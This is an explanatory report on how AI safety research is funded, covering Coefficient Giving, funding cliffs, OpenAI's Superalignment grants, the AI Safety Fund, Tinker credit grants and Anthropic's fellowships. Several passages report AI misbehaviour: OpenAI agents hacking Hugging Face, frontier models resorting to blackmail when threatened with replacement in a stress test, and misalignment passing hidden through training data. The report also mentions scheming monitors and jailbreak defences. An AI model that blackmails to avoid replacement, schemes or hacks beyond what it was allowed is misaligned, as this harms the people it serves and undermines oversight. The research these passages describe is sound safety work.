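# AI company, government and science-foundation money for AI safety research

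## How AI safety research is paid for, and why one funder matters

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims nobody intended. In the technical part, researchers test what a model can do, look inside it to learn how it computes its answers, or design training and monitoring methods that should work even when a model behaves badly. The rest covers policy, law, forecasting and the training of new researchers. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. Universities, government institutes and several dozen nonprofits, most of them small, also do safety research.

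Estimates of how many people do this work are rough. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated about 1,100 full-time posts, some 600 technical and 500 non-technical, by listing organisations and guessing the number of safety staff at each. Its figure of about 90 technical posts at frontier labs is probably too low. One academic researcher objected that the count misses people who work on safety without belonging to a "safety organisation", while a member of a Cambridge institute thought the figure for that institute was too high.

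Few of the nonprofits have anything to sell, so they depend on grants. One of them, Redwood Research, studies how to keep an AI system under control even if it tries to subvert its overseers. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face, and Redwood was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked Alexander Berger, who heads Redwood's main funder, whether such groups would exist without philanthropy, and he said they clearly would not.

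### What the money buys

Money for AI safety research mostly pays for people's time. Timaeus, a small group founded in 2023, uses a branch of mathematical statistics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks develop during training. In 2024 it asked donors for $670,000 to cover eight months of work. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* budgets $500,000 for staff, $55,000 for computing, $30,000 for travel and retreats, and $85,000 for a reserve and the fees of the charity that handled its accounts. Staff accounts for about three-quarters of the total and computing for 8 percent. Each full-time post cost roughly $144,000 a year.

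Computing is a larger expense in newer plans because researchers now delegate some of their research to AI models. Resolution is a nonprofit launched in June 2026 to work on the theory of alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend). It expects to buy large volumes of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill for their models, and to pay for processors for its own experiments. It also offers salaries well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it will not match the company shares that frontier labs give their staff.

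Access to the newest models is harder to buy. In its launch post, Resolution warned that labs now hold back some of their best models from general release for long periods, and may refuse to share them with outside groups that haven't invested heavily in security. A donor can pay for that security, but the lab still has to grant access, and it may not be free to make that decision alone.

### How large one funder is

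Most of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Their fortune still supplies most of the money Coefficient gives. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few other philanthropists were interested in it.

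Its funding has since grown very fast. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. ("Fieldbuilding" means training programmes, events and other ways of bringing people into the work.) In August 2026 it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. The 2026 total includes commitments that grantees will spend over two or three years, so it is not a measure of one year's spending.

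Those figures cover one funder. The best dated estimate for the whole field is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, which last updated it on 1 November 2026. The shares below come from adding up its rows.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Expected in 2026, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
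| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| All others listed | 32 | 6% | 138 | 7% |
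| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient in 2025 exceeds Coefficient's own figure of $351 million because it combines two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Using the lower figure reduces Coefficient's share only to 69 percent. The table counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another. The 2026 figures are expectations, and the OpenAI Foundation's is the least certain because the foundation had not published a list of those grants by November. Without that row, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62 percent. The table also excludes government programmes and the labs' spending on their own safety teams.

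On any of these readings, Coefficient supplies most of the field's money. If anything, the table understates how much the field relies on Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient. He also pays for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Until then, that fund had depended on another technology investor, Jaan Tallinn.

### How a funding cliff arises

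A funding cliff is a sudden, large fall in income when a grant or programme ends and nothing replaces it, which can happen without anyone acting badly.

A research group starts on a topic too new for most funders to judge, and one donor takes the risk while the rest wait. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calls this waiting "funder chicken", in which each funder hopes another will cover the cost so that it can keep its own money for something else. The group then hires people, whose salaries continue for as long as they stay, but the grant typically ends after one to three years. Redwood's latest award, of more than $70 million, runs for two years, and the $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, runs for three.

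When a grant comes up for renewal, the group's future rests on one decision. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This allows quick answers, but it also means that two people's doubts can be enough for a refusal. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that a single programme officer can in effect decide whether a grantee survives, and reports sitting in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Lewars advises wealthy donors and runs a fund, and he acknowledges that this gives him an interest in the argument. But Coefficient's influence over grantees follows from how large a share of the funding it provides, so the case for it doesn't depend on his account.

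Suppose a group of ten people costs $1.44 million a year, at Timaeus's cost per position, and one funder pays 80 percent of it. If that funder leaves, the remaining money would pay for only two people. If the funder had been paying 30 percent, it would pay for seven. New donors might fill the gap, but they need time to decide. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. A group with three months of reserves would have had to dismiss its staff well before then, unless it won one of the fund's faster grants.

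The refusal may have nothing to do with the quality of the work. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a few sub-causes that together made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving, and told the affected grantees that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. Even this small change for the funder removed most of the budget of any organisation that drew most of its income from Good Ventures' grants in one of those sub-causes.

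Timaeus came close to a cliff of this kind. Its start does not quite fit the pattern, because several small funders seeded it. It began with $143,000 for a planned six-month project, from people whom Manifund had given budgets to spend as they saw fit. By mid-2024 it had raised $800,000 from four sources, enough to last until 1 January 2025. It then asked for another $670,000 and received $80,680, or 12 percent. Other funders made up the difference, including Coefficient and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants worth $1,557,000 in January 2025, the month the earlier money was due to run out.

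Timaeus survived, but it reported in 2026 that it never did one of its four proposed projects, on the ways long prompts can break a model's safeguards, and never built the detector for hidden behaviours that it had promised in another. It attributed this partly to the funding shortfall and partly to ordinary changes in research priorities, so the effect of the shortfall alone is unclear.

Funds that regrant money can also depend on the anchor funder. The Long-Term Future Fund got about 45 percent of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy and was trying to become more independent, according to its *April 2023* (2023) report. Its recorded grants fell from $5–6 million a year through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over the kinds of grants it could make, so a loss of anchor funding would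 not fully explain it. The closure left small groups that had counted on the fund as a second source of money with one fewer place to apply.

### Resolution and its sole funder

In July 2026 Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient, which is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant and the largest single case of dependence on a single funder. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for computing. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmation. The $160 million is about as much as all the other funders in Manifund's table gave in total in 2025.

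Some of Resolution's founders worked at Timaeus, which has now merged into the new organisation. Others, including Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, came from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, where they ran the Alignment Project, a government-led grant programme. The founders' earlier work drew on money from a government and half a dozen private funders, but Resolution says Coefficient will be its only funder at first. It says it plans to raise larger sums from a mix of sources once it has results to show.

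There is a good case for taking the money on those terms. Resolution plans to reach 40 to 80 staff within two years and believes that superintelligent AI could arrive within a few years. On that view, spending a year assembling six smaller grants might do more harm than depending on one funder. It is hard to see who else could have provided funding at that scale. The risk comes when the grant is up for renewal. Apart from Coefficient, only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expect to give clearly more than $100 million to the whole field in 2026, so replacing the base grant alone would take a large part of either one's annual budget.

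Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that the field's philanthropy is concentrated in Coefficient and Good Ventures, which have blind spots that others could correct. It adds that many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source. Some have diversified their funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit.

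### Other funders, and two ways that money can bend research

Three kinds of funder could make AI safety research less dependent on Coefficient. AI companies give outside researchers cash, computing credits and fellowships. Governments run grant programmes, such as the UK's Alignment Project. Foundations funded by technology fortunes, including Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation, pay for research in universities and nonprofits.

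Each funder has its own interests, which can affect research in two ways that people often confuse. A conflict of interest exists when a researcher or funder could gain from a particular finding or from silence. Agenda capture happens when a funder's interests determine which questions a field studies, even if researchers report every result honestly.

If a frontier lab pays a university group to test whether the lab's model deceives its users, the group has a conflict of interest, because it would like a second grant and might not get one if the result is alarming. The conflict exists even if the group reports everything it finds. A lab that funds many groups can also choose the field's questions, even if every paper is correct. For example, it might pay twenty scrupulous groups to study deception because it knows how to use the answers, while nobody studies whether it should delay its next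 model.

Disclosure helps with the first problem. When Adam Gleave of FAR.AI recommended Timaeus to donors on Manifund, he added that he advised the group informally and that its founder worked from FAR.AI's office space, which might earn FAR.AI a little money if Timaeus grew. Readers could then discount his praise. With agenda capture, there may be no biased statement to discount, and the missing work will get done only if another funder pays for it.

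In October 2026, Coefficient explained what happens to the shares when it or Good Ventures invests in a company working on AI or biosecurity. Manifund reports that they normally donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect. That removes one motive for favouring a company, but Coefficient still chooses the topics for more than half of the field's philanthropic money. It has admitted that it was slow to see that progress in AI had made technical safety research more worth funding. This was an error of judgement rather than capture, since Coefficient gained nothing by it, but researchers with good technical proposals had few other funders to approach. One was the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a small multi-donor fund that was already paying for some of that work.

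## Grant calls run by AI companies

Researchers turned down by Coefficient can also apply to AI companies. Several have run open calls for grant applications, with stated topics, amounts and deadlines. The best documented is OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, because OpenAI's nonprofit had to report its grant recipients to the US tax authorities.

### The Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI used the word "superalignment" for aligning AI systems far more capable than people, and gave the same name to a team it set up in mid-2023 to work on the problem. The company usually aligned its models by having people judge their answers and then training the models towards the answers people preferred. *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI's announcement of the grant call, gives an example of where this could fail. If a superhuman model wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably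 tell whether the code was safe to run.

In December 2023 OpenAI, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million to outside researchers for AI safety research. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could ask for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, since OpenAI wanted to bring new people into the field.

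The call named weak-to-strong generalisation as a priority, meaning the study of what a strong model learns when a weaker supervisor trains it. People will be the weaker supervisors when they train superhuman systems. OpenAI also wanted research on interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings and might one day yield a lie detector for AI, and on scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people check the output of other AI systems. It also welcomed proposals on honesty, resistance to attack and new tests. The Superalignment team, which ran the call, published its own experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation that same month, so applicants could see which questions interested the team.

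OpenAI promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline, which was 18 February 2024 according to Aschenbrenner's *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023), a short post by one of the people who set up the call. The Survival and Flourishing Fund took more than five months over the same step in 2026. The University of Virginia, where one of the winners works, reports that OpenAI funded only 50 of 2,700 proposals. To answer everyone on time, the reviewers would have had to assess almost a hundred proposals a day, which would have left little time to question applicants.

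With odds below 2 percent, no applicant could count on winning. A group that had just lost its main funder might submit a very good proposal and still get nothing, so the call could do little to replace lost funding and was better suited to starting new projects.

### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, about two months after applicants were due to hear back. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had both worked on the call, had just left the company. Leike wrote on leaving that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had pledged the team 20 percent of its computing power over four years, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Unnamed sources told Fortune (2024) that senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for more computing power, and that the shortage held back its more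 ambitious ideas.

OpenAI does not seem to have cancelled any grants when it dissolved the team. Its nonprofit reported fourteen of them for 2024, and the University of Oxford announced one that November, six months after the dissolution (*Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research*, 2024). But the grantees lost the people who had picked them and might have argued for a second grant.

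OpenAI does not appear to have held another round of Superalignment grants. It has also closed other safety teams, including AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment, which The Next Web describes as Superalignment's successor, in February 2026. OpenAI still funds outside researchers in other ways. It gave £5.6 million to the UK's Alignment Project, according to the AI Security Institute, and started a fellowship in 2026. A later call for grant proposals concerned the effects of AI on the economy and society. Chalfant (2026) reported the winners in August in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*.

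### Where the $10 million went

American charities list their larger grants in an annual tax return. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation reported $7,610,333 in grants. It labelled fourteen of them, totalling $4,927,000, as superalignment research grants.

| Recipient | Superalignment grants reported for 2024 |
|---|---|
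| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two grants) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
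| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| Total | $4,927,000 |

All the recipients are universities or academic institutes except EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The median grant was $215,000, enough to pay for one researcher for about a year and a half at Timaeus's cost per post. No grant came near the $2 million maximum. Redwood and most of the other nonprofits that depend on Coefficient's funding are not listed, though the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, received $333,333 under a separate heading. This suggests the programme did more to bring new academic groups into the field than to give existing organisations a second source of income.

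The fourteen grants make up only about half of the promised $10 million and, if each was a single award, cover 14 of the 50 winning proposals. If the rest was paid, it must have reached the winners some other way. The nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 to individuals or foreign organisations in 2024, yet Oxford was among the winners. The company or Schmidt may have paid such awards directly, or the nonprofit may have paid them in a later year. If the full $10 million was paid, the other 36 awards averaged about $141,000, close to the size of a student fellowship. That would fit a programme with a few large grants for professors and many fellowships for students.

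It is also unclear how much of the money was OpenAI's own. The nonprofit received $5,023,159 in donations in 2023 and $4,433 in 2024, and OpenAI did not name the donors in the return. The 2023 figure may be Schmidt's contribution, since it is very close to half of $10 million. In that case, Schmidt could have paid for every grant in the table, while OpenAI supplied the topics, the reviewers and the name.

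Whoever paid for them, the fourteen grants were small in total. Coefficient committed about 34 times as much to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation now plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, Observer (2026) reported.

### What recipients did with the money

Yu Meng, a computer scientist at Virginia, received $200,000, the amount given in both the university's account and the tax return. Meng planned to study how models can learn from incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent labels, because human supervision often has these faults. The project also compares training data from people with training data from AI systems, in case future models can do some of the teaching. Both questions are closely related to weak-to-strong generalisation.

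At Oxford, the grant pays for a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, who uses interpretability methods to study how large language models reason. Philip Torr, a professor of engineering, leads the project. OpenAI set the broad topic, but Venhoff's own research agenda formed the core of the proposal. The university did not disclose the amount or length of the award. The length matters to a doctoral student because a doctorate usually takes much longer than a one-year Superalignment fellowship.

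Both universities were celebrating a prize for work not yet done, so their accounts are evidence only of plans. Papers are harder to connect to the programme. In the acknowledgements of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), one author, identified only as RS, thanks Stanford Data Science and an OpenAI Superalignment grant. Some co-authors thank Open Philanthropy, and another thanks Google and the US National Science Foundation. The paper's subject, technical work that supports the governance of AI, was not among the topics that OpenAI had named. The grant seems to have supported a researcher who was also free to do other work, and it is unclear how much of this paper it paid for.

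### The AI Safety Fund

OpenAI's nonprofit also gave $1 million in 2024 to the AI Safety Fund, a pooled fund in which several donors contribute and one body chooses the grants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the fund in October 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) puts the initial commitment at over $10 million, including money from Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed.

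Schmidt also helped fund the Fast Grants, and Tallinn was the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A researcher who applied to all three programmes would therefore have reached some of the same donors more than once.

The AI Safety Fund had a narrower purpose than the Fast Grants. It was mainly meant to pay for new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Earlier in 2023, the companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. They described the fund as an important part of keeping that pledge. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* similarly limited later calls to research that identifies serious risks from frontier models, evaluates ways of dealing with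 them or puts safeguards into practice.

At first the Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, administered the fund. A committee of independent experts, AI company experts and people with grantmaking experience advised it. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, then began managing the fund directly.

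The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists eleven new grants worth more than $5 million in total, an average of more than $450,000 each. The forum received over 100 proposals and funded roughly one in ten, a far higher share than in OpenAI's call. Four of the eleven recipients are universities, including Morgan State University, which is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. FAR.AI, which already had Coefficient among its main supporters, also won a grant, giving it an additional source of funding that most Superalignment recipients did not need.

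These grantees do not seem to have lost any funding in the handover. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that they had received their money, and it mentioned no cancelled awards. But it gave no payment dates, and the fund had issued its calls late in the previous year, so some applicants may have waited many months, which is a long time for a small group with little in reserve.

Future applicants have more reason to worry. The forum said it would spend the remaining money, probably less than half of the original sum after these eleven grants and an earlier round, on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks. It announced no new donations. The companies' association also now runs a process that an outside body used to run, although many of the projects test products like theirs. Pooling donations protects grantees when one donor drops out, but here the administrator closed while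 the donors stayed, a risk that a researcher comparing lists of donors could easily overlook.

### Grants paid in credits

Some companies fund researchers with credits for their own services. Thinking Machines Lab sells access to Tinker, a service for training open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for research on the safety of such models. Researchers use the credits to pay for training jobs.

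This suits some safety research very well. One suggested topic is whether built-in safeguards can survive further training. To find out, a researcher has to train safeguards into a model, train it again in ways designed to remove them, and repeat this with many kinds of attack. Another topic is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Research on either topic can require a great deal of computing, and a doctoral student whose salary a university already pays may need little else.

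Applicants sent a one-page summary with their CVs by 25 September, and Thinking Machines Lab promised in *Safety Research Grants* to review proposals within a week of the deadline. The company also offered up to six months of support, with regular check-ins. The credits expire twelve months after the company issues them.

Credits cannot pay salaries, so they do not help a group keep its staff when its funding runs out. A full credit grant would have covered nearly all of the computing in Timaeus's $670,000 budget, if the experiments could run on Tinker, but Timaeus would still have had to raise the other $620,000. OpenAI's student fellowship split its money evenly between stipend and research costs, so credits could have replaced at most the research half. Researchers also cannot spend Tinker credits on processors or services that other companies sell.

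Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) also restricts researchers to using the credits for the project they proposed. Government employees cannot apply unless they work for an accredited academic institution, which seems to rule out staff of the UK AI Security Institute. The company refuses to pay overhead, the charge that universities add to a grant for buildings and administration. If a university insists on overhead, the researcher must persuade it to waive the charge, find the money elsewhere or turn the grant down.

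The conditions on publishing are more troubling. Researchers own their results, and the company encourages them to publish under an open licence. But if their paper refers to the company, or uses or builds on materials it provided, they must send the company a copy and wait for written approval. Those materials include components of the company's services, so most papers based on Tinker experiments would probably need approval. The terms set no deadline for the company's answer and do not limit its grounds for refusal. If a researcher found that an hour of training removed the safeguards from the company's own open-weight model, Inkling, the company could hold up the paper. It may never do so, and a university can negotiate a separate agreement that overrides the terms, but a lone researcher has less bargaining power.

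The terms also let the company use the results for any legal purpose, including training and improving its products. This matters more for work the researcher never publishes, because the open licence named in the terms already lets anyone use published results commercially.

Credits probably cost the company less than their stated value, because it counts them at the price it charges customers but pays only to run the processors. Researchers also learn to use its product. Thinking Machines Lab had already given credits for general academic work through its *Tinker* grants, which offered $250 per student for teaching and $5,000 or more for research projects.

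The company does give cash for some research. According to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, the company offered grants of $100,000 plus $25,000 in credits in a call that closed in June 2026. The grants were for work on how models communicate with people in real time, and the company had recently released a preview of its own real-time models. Recipients could use the money to hire someone, but the safety researchers who applied two months later had to find their salaries elsewhere.

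## Safety fellowships run by AI companies

Most of the traceable money from these grant calls went to universities and established research groups. Fellowships can also support people who have never worked on safety, because each one pays a single person for a fixed term and usually provides a mentor and money for computing. Anthropic has run a fellowship since early 2025, and OpenAI started one in September 2026.

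### From application to publication

Anthropic announced its Fellows Program in December 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Over the previous year, its researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, many of whom were new to safety research. The company wanted more of these collaborations and believed that many good engineers would move into the field if someone paid them and showed them where to start.

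Applicants do not need a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning, and Anthropic says successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Applicants must be able to program fluently in Python. They also need the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows. Constellation, which runs a research centre in Berkeley, handles the applications. Anthropic told applicants for its May and July 2026 cohorts that they would supply references, take technical assessments, sit interviews and then discuss research.

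Competition for these fellowships is probably stiff. MATS is a similar programme that isn't run by an AI company. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026, or one place for every eighteen applicants. Anthropic pays its fellows much more than MATS does.

Successful applicants then find a mentor. Anthropic's researchers pitch projects they want done, and the fellows choose only from these and work out the details with the person who made the pitch. Potential mentors include Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team. The subjects include scalable oversight, interpretability, security, the possible welfare of AI systems, and "model organisms", which are models or situations that researchers set up to produce bad behaviour so that they can study it.

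Fellows then work full-time for four months, from home or at shared workspaces in Berkeley or London. They are not Anthropic employees. In the pilot, Anthropic offered them weekly research meetings and a group chat with the mentors, and required every project to use open-source models or public APIs (interfaces that let any customer send requests to a model). Anthropic has since loosened the rule slightly, and fellows now "primarily" use these.

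Because fellows work with public tools, researchers elsewhere can repeat their experiments. However, fellows cannot count on studying Anthropic's unreleased models or training data. The fellowship therefore does little to solve the access problem that worried Resolution's founders, although fellows can talk every week to people who have that access.

Fellows aim to produce something public, usually a paper, and some have also released tools. One project produced a method for drawing attribution graphs, which partly show the steps a model took internally to reach an answer. The fellows published the code, so researchers outside Anthropic can trace those steps in a supported model, change an internal feature and see whether the answer changes.

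Other projects have been most useful to the sponsor. One fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The method blocks a whole class of attacks based on a handful of examples. Anthropic says it became a key part of the company's protections for models released under ASL-3, one of the stricter levels in its safety policy.

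### What a fellow costs

The stipend has almost doubled since the pilot, but the fellowship is shorter. The totals below assume 26 weeks for the pilot and 17 weeks for the current programme.

| | Pilot, 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months | 4 months |
| Weekly stipend | $2,100 | $3,850 |
| Stipend for the whole term | $54,600 | $65,450 |
| Computing and other research costs, per month | about $10,000 | about $15,000 |
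| Research costs for the whole term | about $60,000 | about $60,000 |
| Total per fellow | about $115,000 | about $125,000 |
| Total per fellow per month | about $19,000 | about $31,000 |

*This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) also puts the current stipend at a little over $65,000. Fellows in Britain receive £2,310 a week and those in Canada 4,300 Canadian dollars, both worth somewhat less than $3,850. The totals leave out benefits, office space and the mentors' time. They may also overstate what Anthropic pays for computing, since a fellow who spends the computing budget on Claude is buying from Anthropic itself.

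Anthropic's terms are generous for the field. The stipend is worth about $200,000 a year, while Timaeus budgeted $144,000 for a full-time post. Timaeus also planned to spend $55,000 on computing for its whole staff over eight months, and a single Anthropic fellow can spend more than that in four. MATS pays a lower stipend of $19,200 for its twelve-week summer programme in 2027, or $1,600 a week, but it also provides free housing and food. Its fellows get $24,000 of computing.

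More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's programme since early 2025. That would be fourteen cohorts of the pilot's size, so the later cohorts must have been much larger. At $115,000 to $125,000 each, 200 fellows would have cost roughly $23 million to $25 million. This is more than twice what OpenAI and Eric Schmidt promised for the Superalignment Fast Grants, but about 7 percent of what Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025.

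### Agentic misalignment and subliminal learning

In one four-month mentored project, fellows studied agentic misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that a model chooses for itself while it carries out tasks with some independence. They put 16 frontier models from several companies into simulated corporate settings where the models could send emails without approval and read sensitive information. The fellows then gave the models a reason to misbehave, such as a plan to replace them or a conflict over their goals.

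Anthropic reports that models from different labs resorted to harmful behaviour in these situations, including blackmail. The study tested 16 models, which matters because blackmail by only one might have been caused by a mistake in one company's training. The same behaviour in models from several labs suggests a more general cause in how companies build them. The study was a stress test, with situations built to put the models under pressure, so it does not measure how often an AI agent would do such a thing in an ordinary office.

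In the second project, on subliminal learning, the fellows trained a "student" model on sequences of numbers written by a "teacher" model that preferred owls. The student came to prefer owls too, though the training data contained only numbers. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, and rigorous filtering of the data did not prevent it.

The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model, the starting point from which developers make more specialised versions. The signal therefore probably depends on details of that base model, since a different model might also have learned a code for owls if the numbers had contained one. This would explain why a filter that looks for suspicious content misses the signal.

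The finding matters because developers often train one model on text written by another. A company might check that text line by line, find nothing wrong and still pass on a fault. The result also suggests that using a teacher built on a different base model would be a partial remedy. The project's fellows included Alex Cloud and Minh Le, and their mentors included Samuel Marks and Owain Evans.

Neither project needed access to company secrets. The first used models from many companies, and the second required a team to train its own teacher and student models. An independent group with the same budget could have done both, and the results are as useful to Anthropic's competitors as to Anthropic.

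### Papers, job offers and the missing comparison

Anthropic has published several success rates for the programme, and they measure different things. It told applicants for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 that over 80 percent of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40 percent had received a full-time job offer. In a later advertisement, it attributed the 80 percent to one earlier cohort and gave a range of 25 to 50 percent for job offers. Its most recent figures, which cover the programme since early 2025, are that over 65 percent of fellows have published work from their fellowship and over 35 percent of those in past cohorts went on to join the company.

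The fall from 80 to 65 percent could have causes other than a decline in the programme. Fellows can produce a paper some time before publishing it, and those in recent cohorts have had less time to do either. The 80 percent figure may also be based on very few people. Rumage connects it with the first cohort, and in a group of 10 to 15, one extra paper raises the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

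The job figures are more consistent with each other. If at most 50 percent of each cohort received job offers and more than 35 percent of fellows joined the company, then more than 70 percent of those with offers accepted, unless some fellows joined later through ordinary hiring.

None of these rates measures the fellowship's own effect. Anthropic chooses people who do well in technical tests and can discuss research sensibly. Such people are more likely than others to publish papers and get jobs at AI companies, and some would have done so without the programme.

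A fair test would need a comparison group. Anthropic could, for example, follow the applicants who reached the last stage and narrowly missed a place. If half of them published a safety paper within the same period, the fellowship would explain about 15 of the 65 percentage points, but if only 5 percent did, it would explain about 60. The published figures are equally consistent with both cases.

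The same problem affects the rest of the field. MATS has surveyed its alumni about their careers and how much the programme contributed to them, but it warns that successful and engaged alumni were the most likely to answer. It adds that alumni's own views of its contribution are not "a controlled estimate". Anthropic has an advantage in that it knows whom it has hired without a survey, but even a reliable count of hires doesn't show what those people would have done without the fellowship.

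### From safety to the rest of the company

The programme at first covered only safety, but by January 2026 Anthropic was also taking applications for a separate security fellowship, on the grounds that models had become useful for real cybersecurity work and that Claude could beat human teams in some competitions. Fellows had already built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agents also found two previously unknown flaws. The results show that automated theft can now cover its costs, which is useful information for attackers as well as defenders.

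Later in 2026 Anthropic extended the fellowship "across teams", with five tracks: safety, security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. The stipend and computing budget stayed the same, but the stated aim changed from speeding up AI safety research to fostering "AI research and engineering talent". By September Anthropic had renamed the economics and societal impacts track the Anthropic Institute Fellows, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

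The reinforcement learning track shows how far the programme has moved beyond safety research. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. An environment is a set of tasks and a way of scoring them. Fellows on this track may build environments for safety-related tasks or study how models generalise from their training. They may also build environments that make Claude more capable in a subject they know well, which is ordinary product development.

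Anthropic openly distinguishes fellows who work on safety and security, whom Constellation supports, from those on what it calls capabilities-focused projects, whom it supports itself. The company also said it was working to separate the two groups' applications. Anyone counting Anthropic's fellows as safety researchers now has to check which track they were on. It is unclear whether the total of more than 200 fellows includes people from the newer tracks. If it does, the programme has spent less on safety than the $23 million to $25 million estimated above.

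### The STEM fellowships

Anthropic also runs STEM fellowships for scientists and engineers, which are separate from the similarly named Fellows Program. Anthropic advertised the first STEM fellowship in spring 2026. It ran from 15 June to 15 September at the company's San Francisco office and paid about $3,800 a week. Unlike safety fellows, STEM fellows could use Anthropic's internal evaluation tools.

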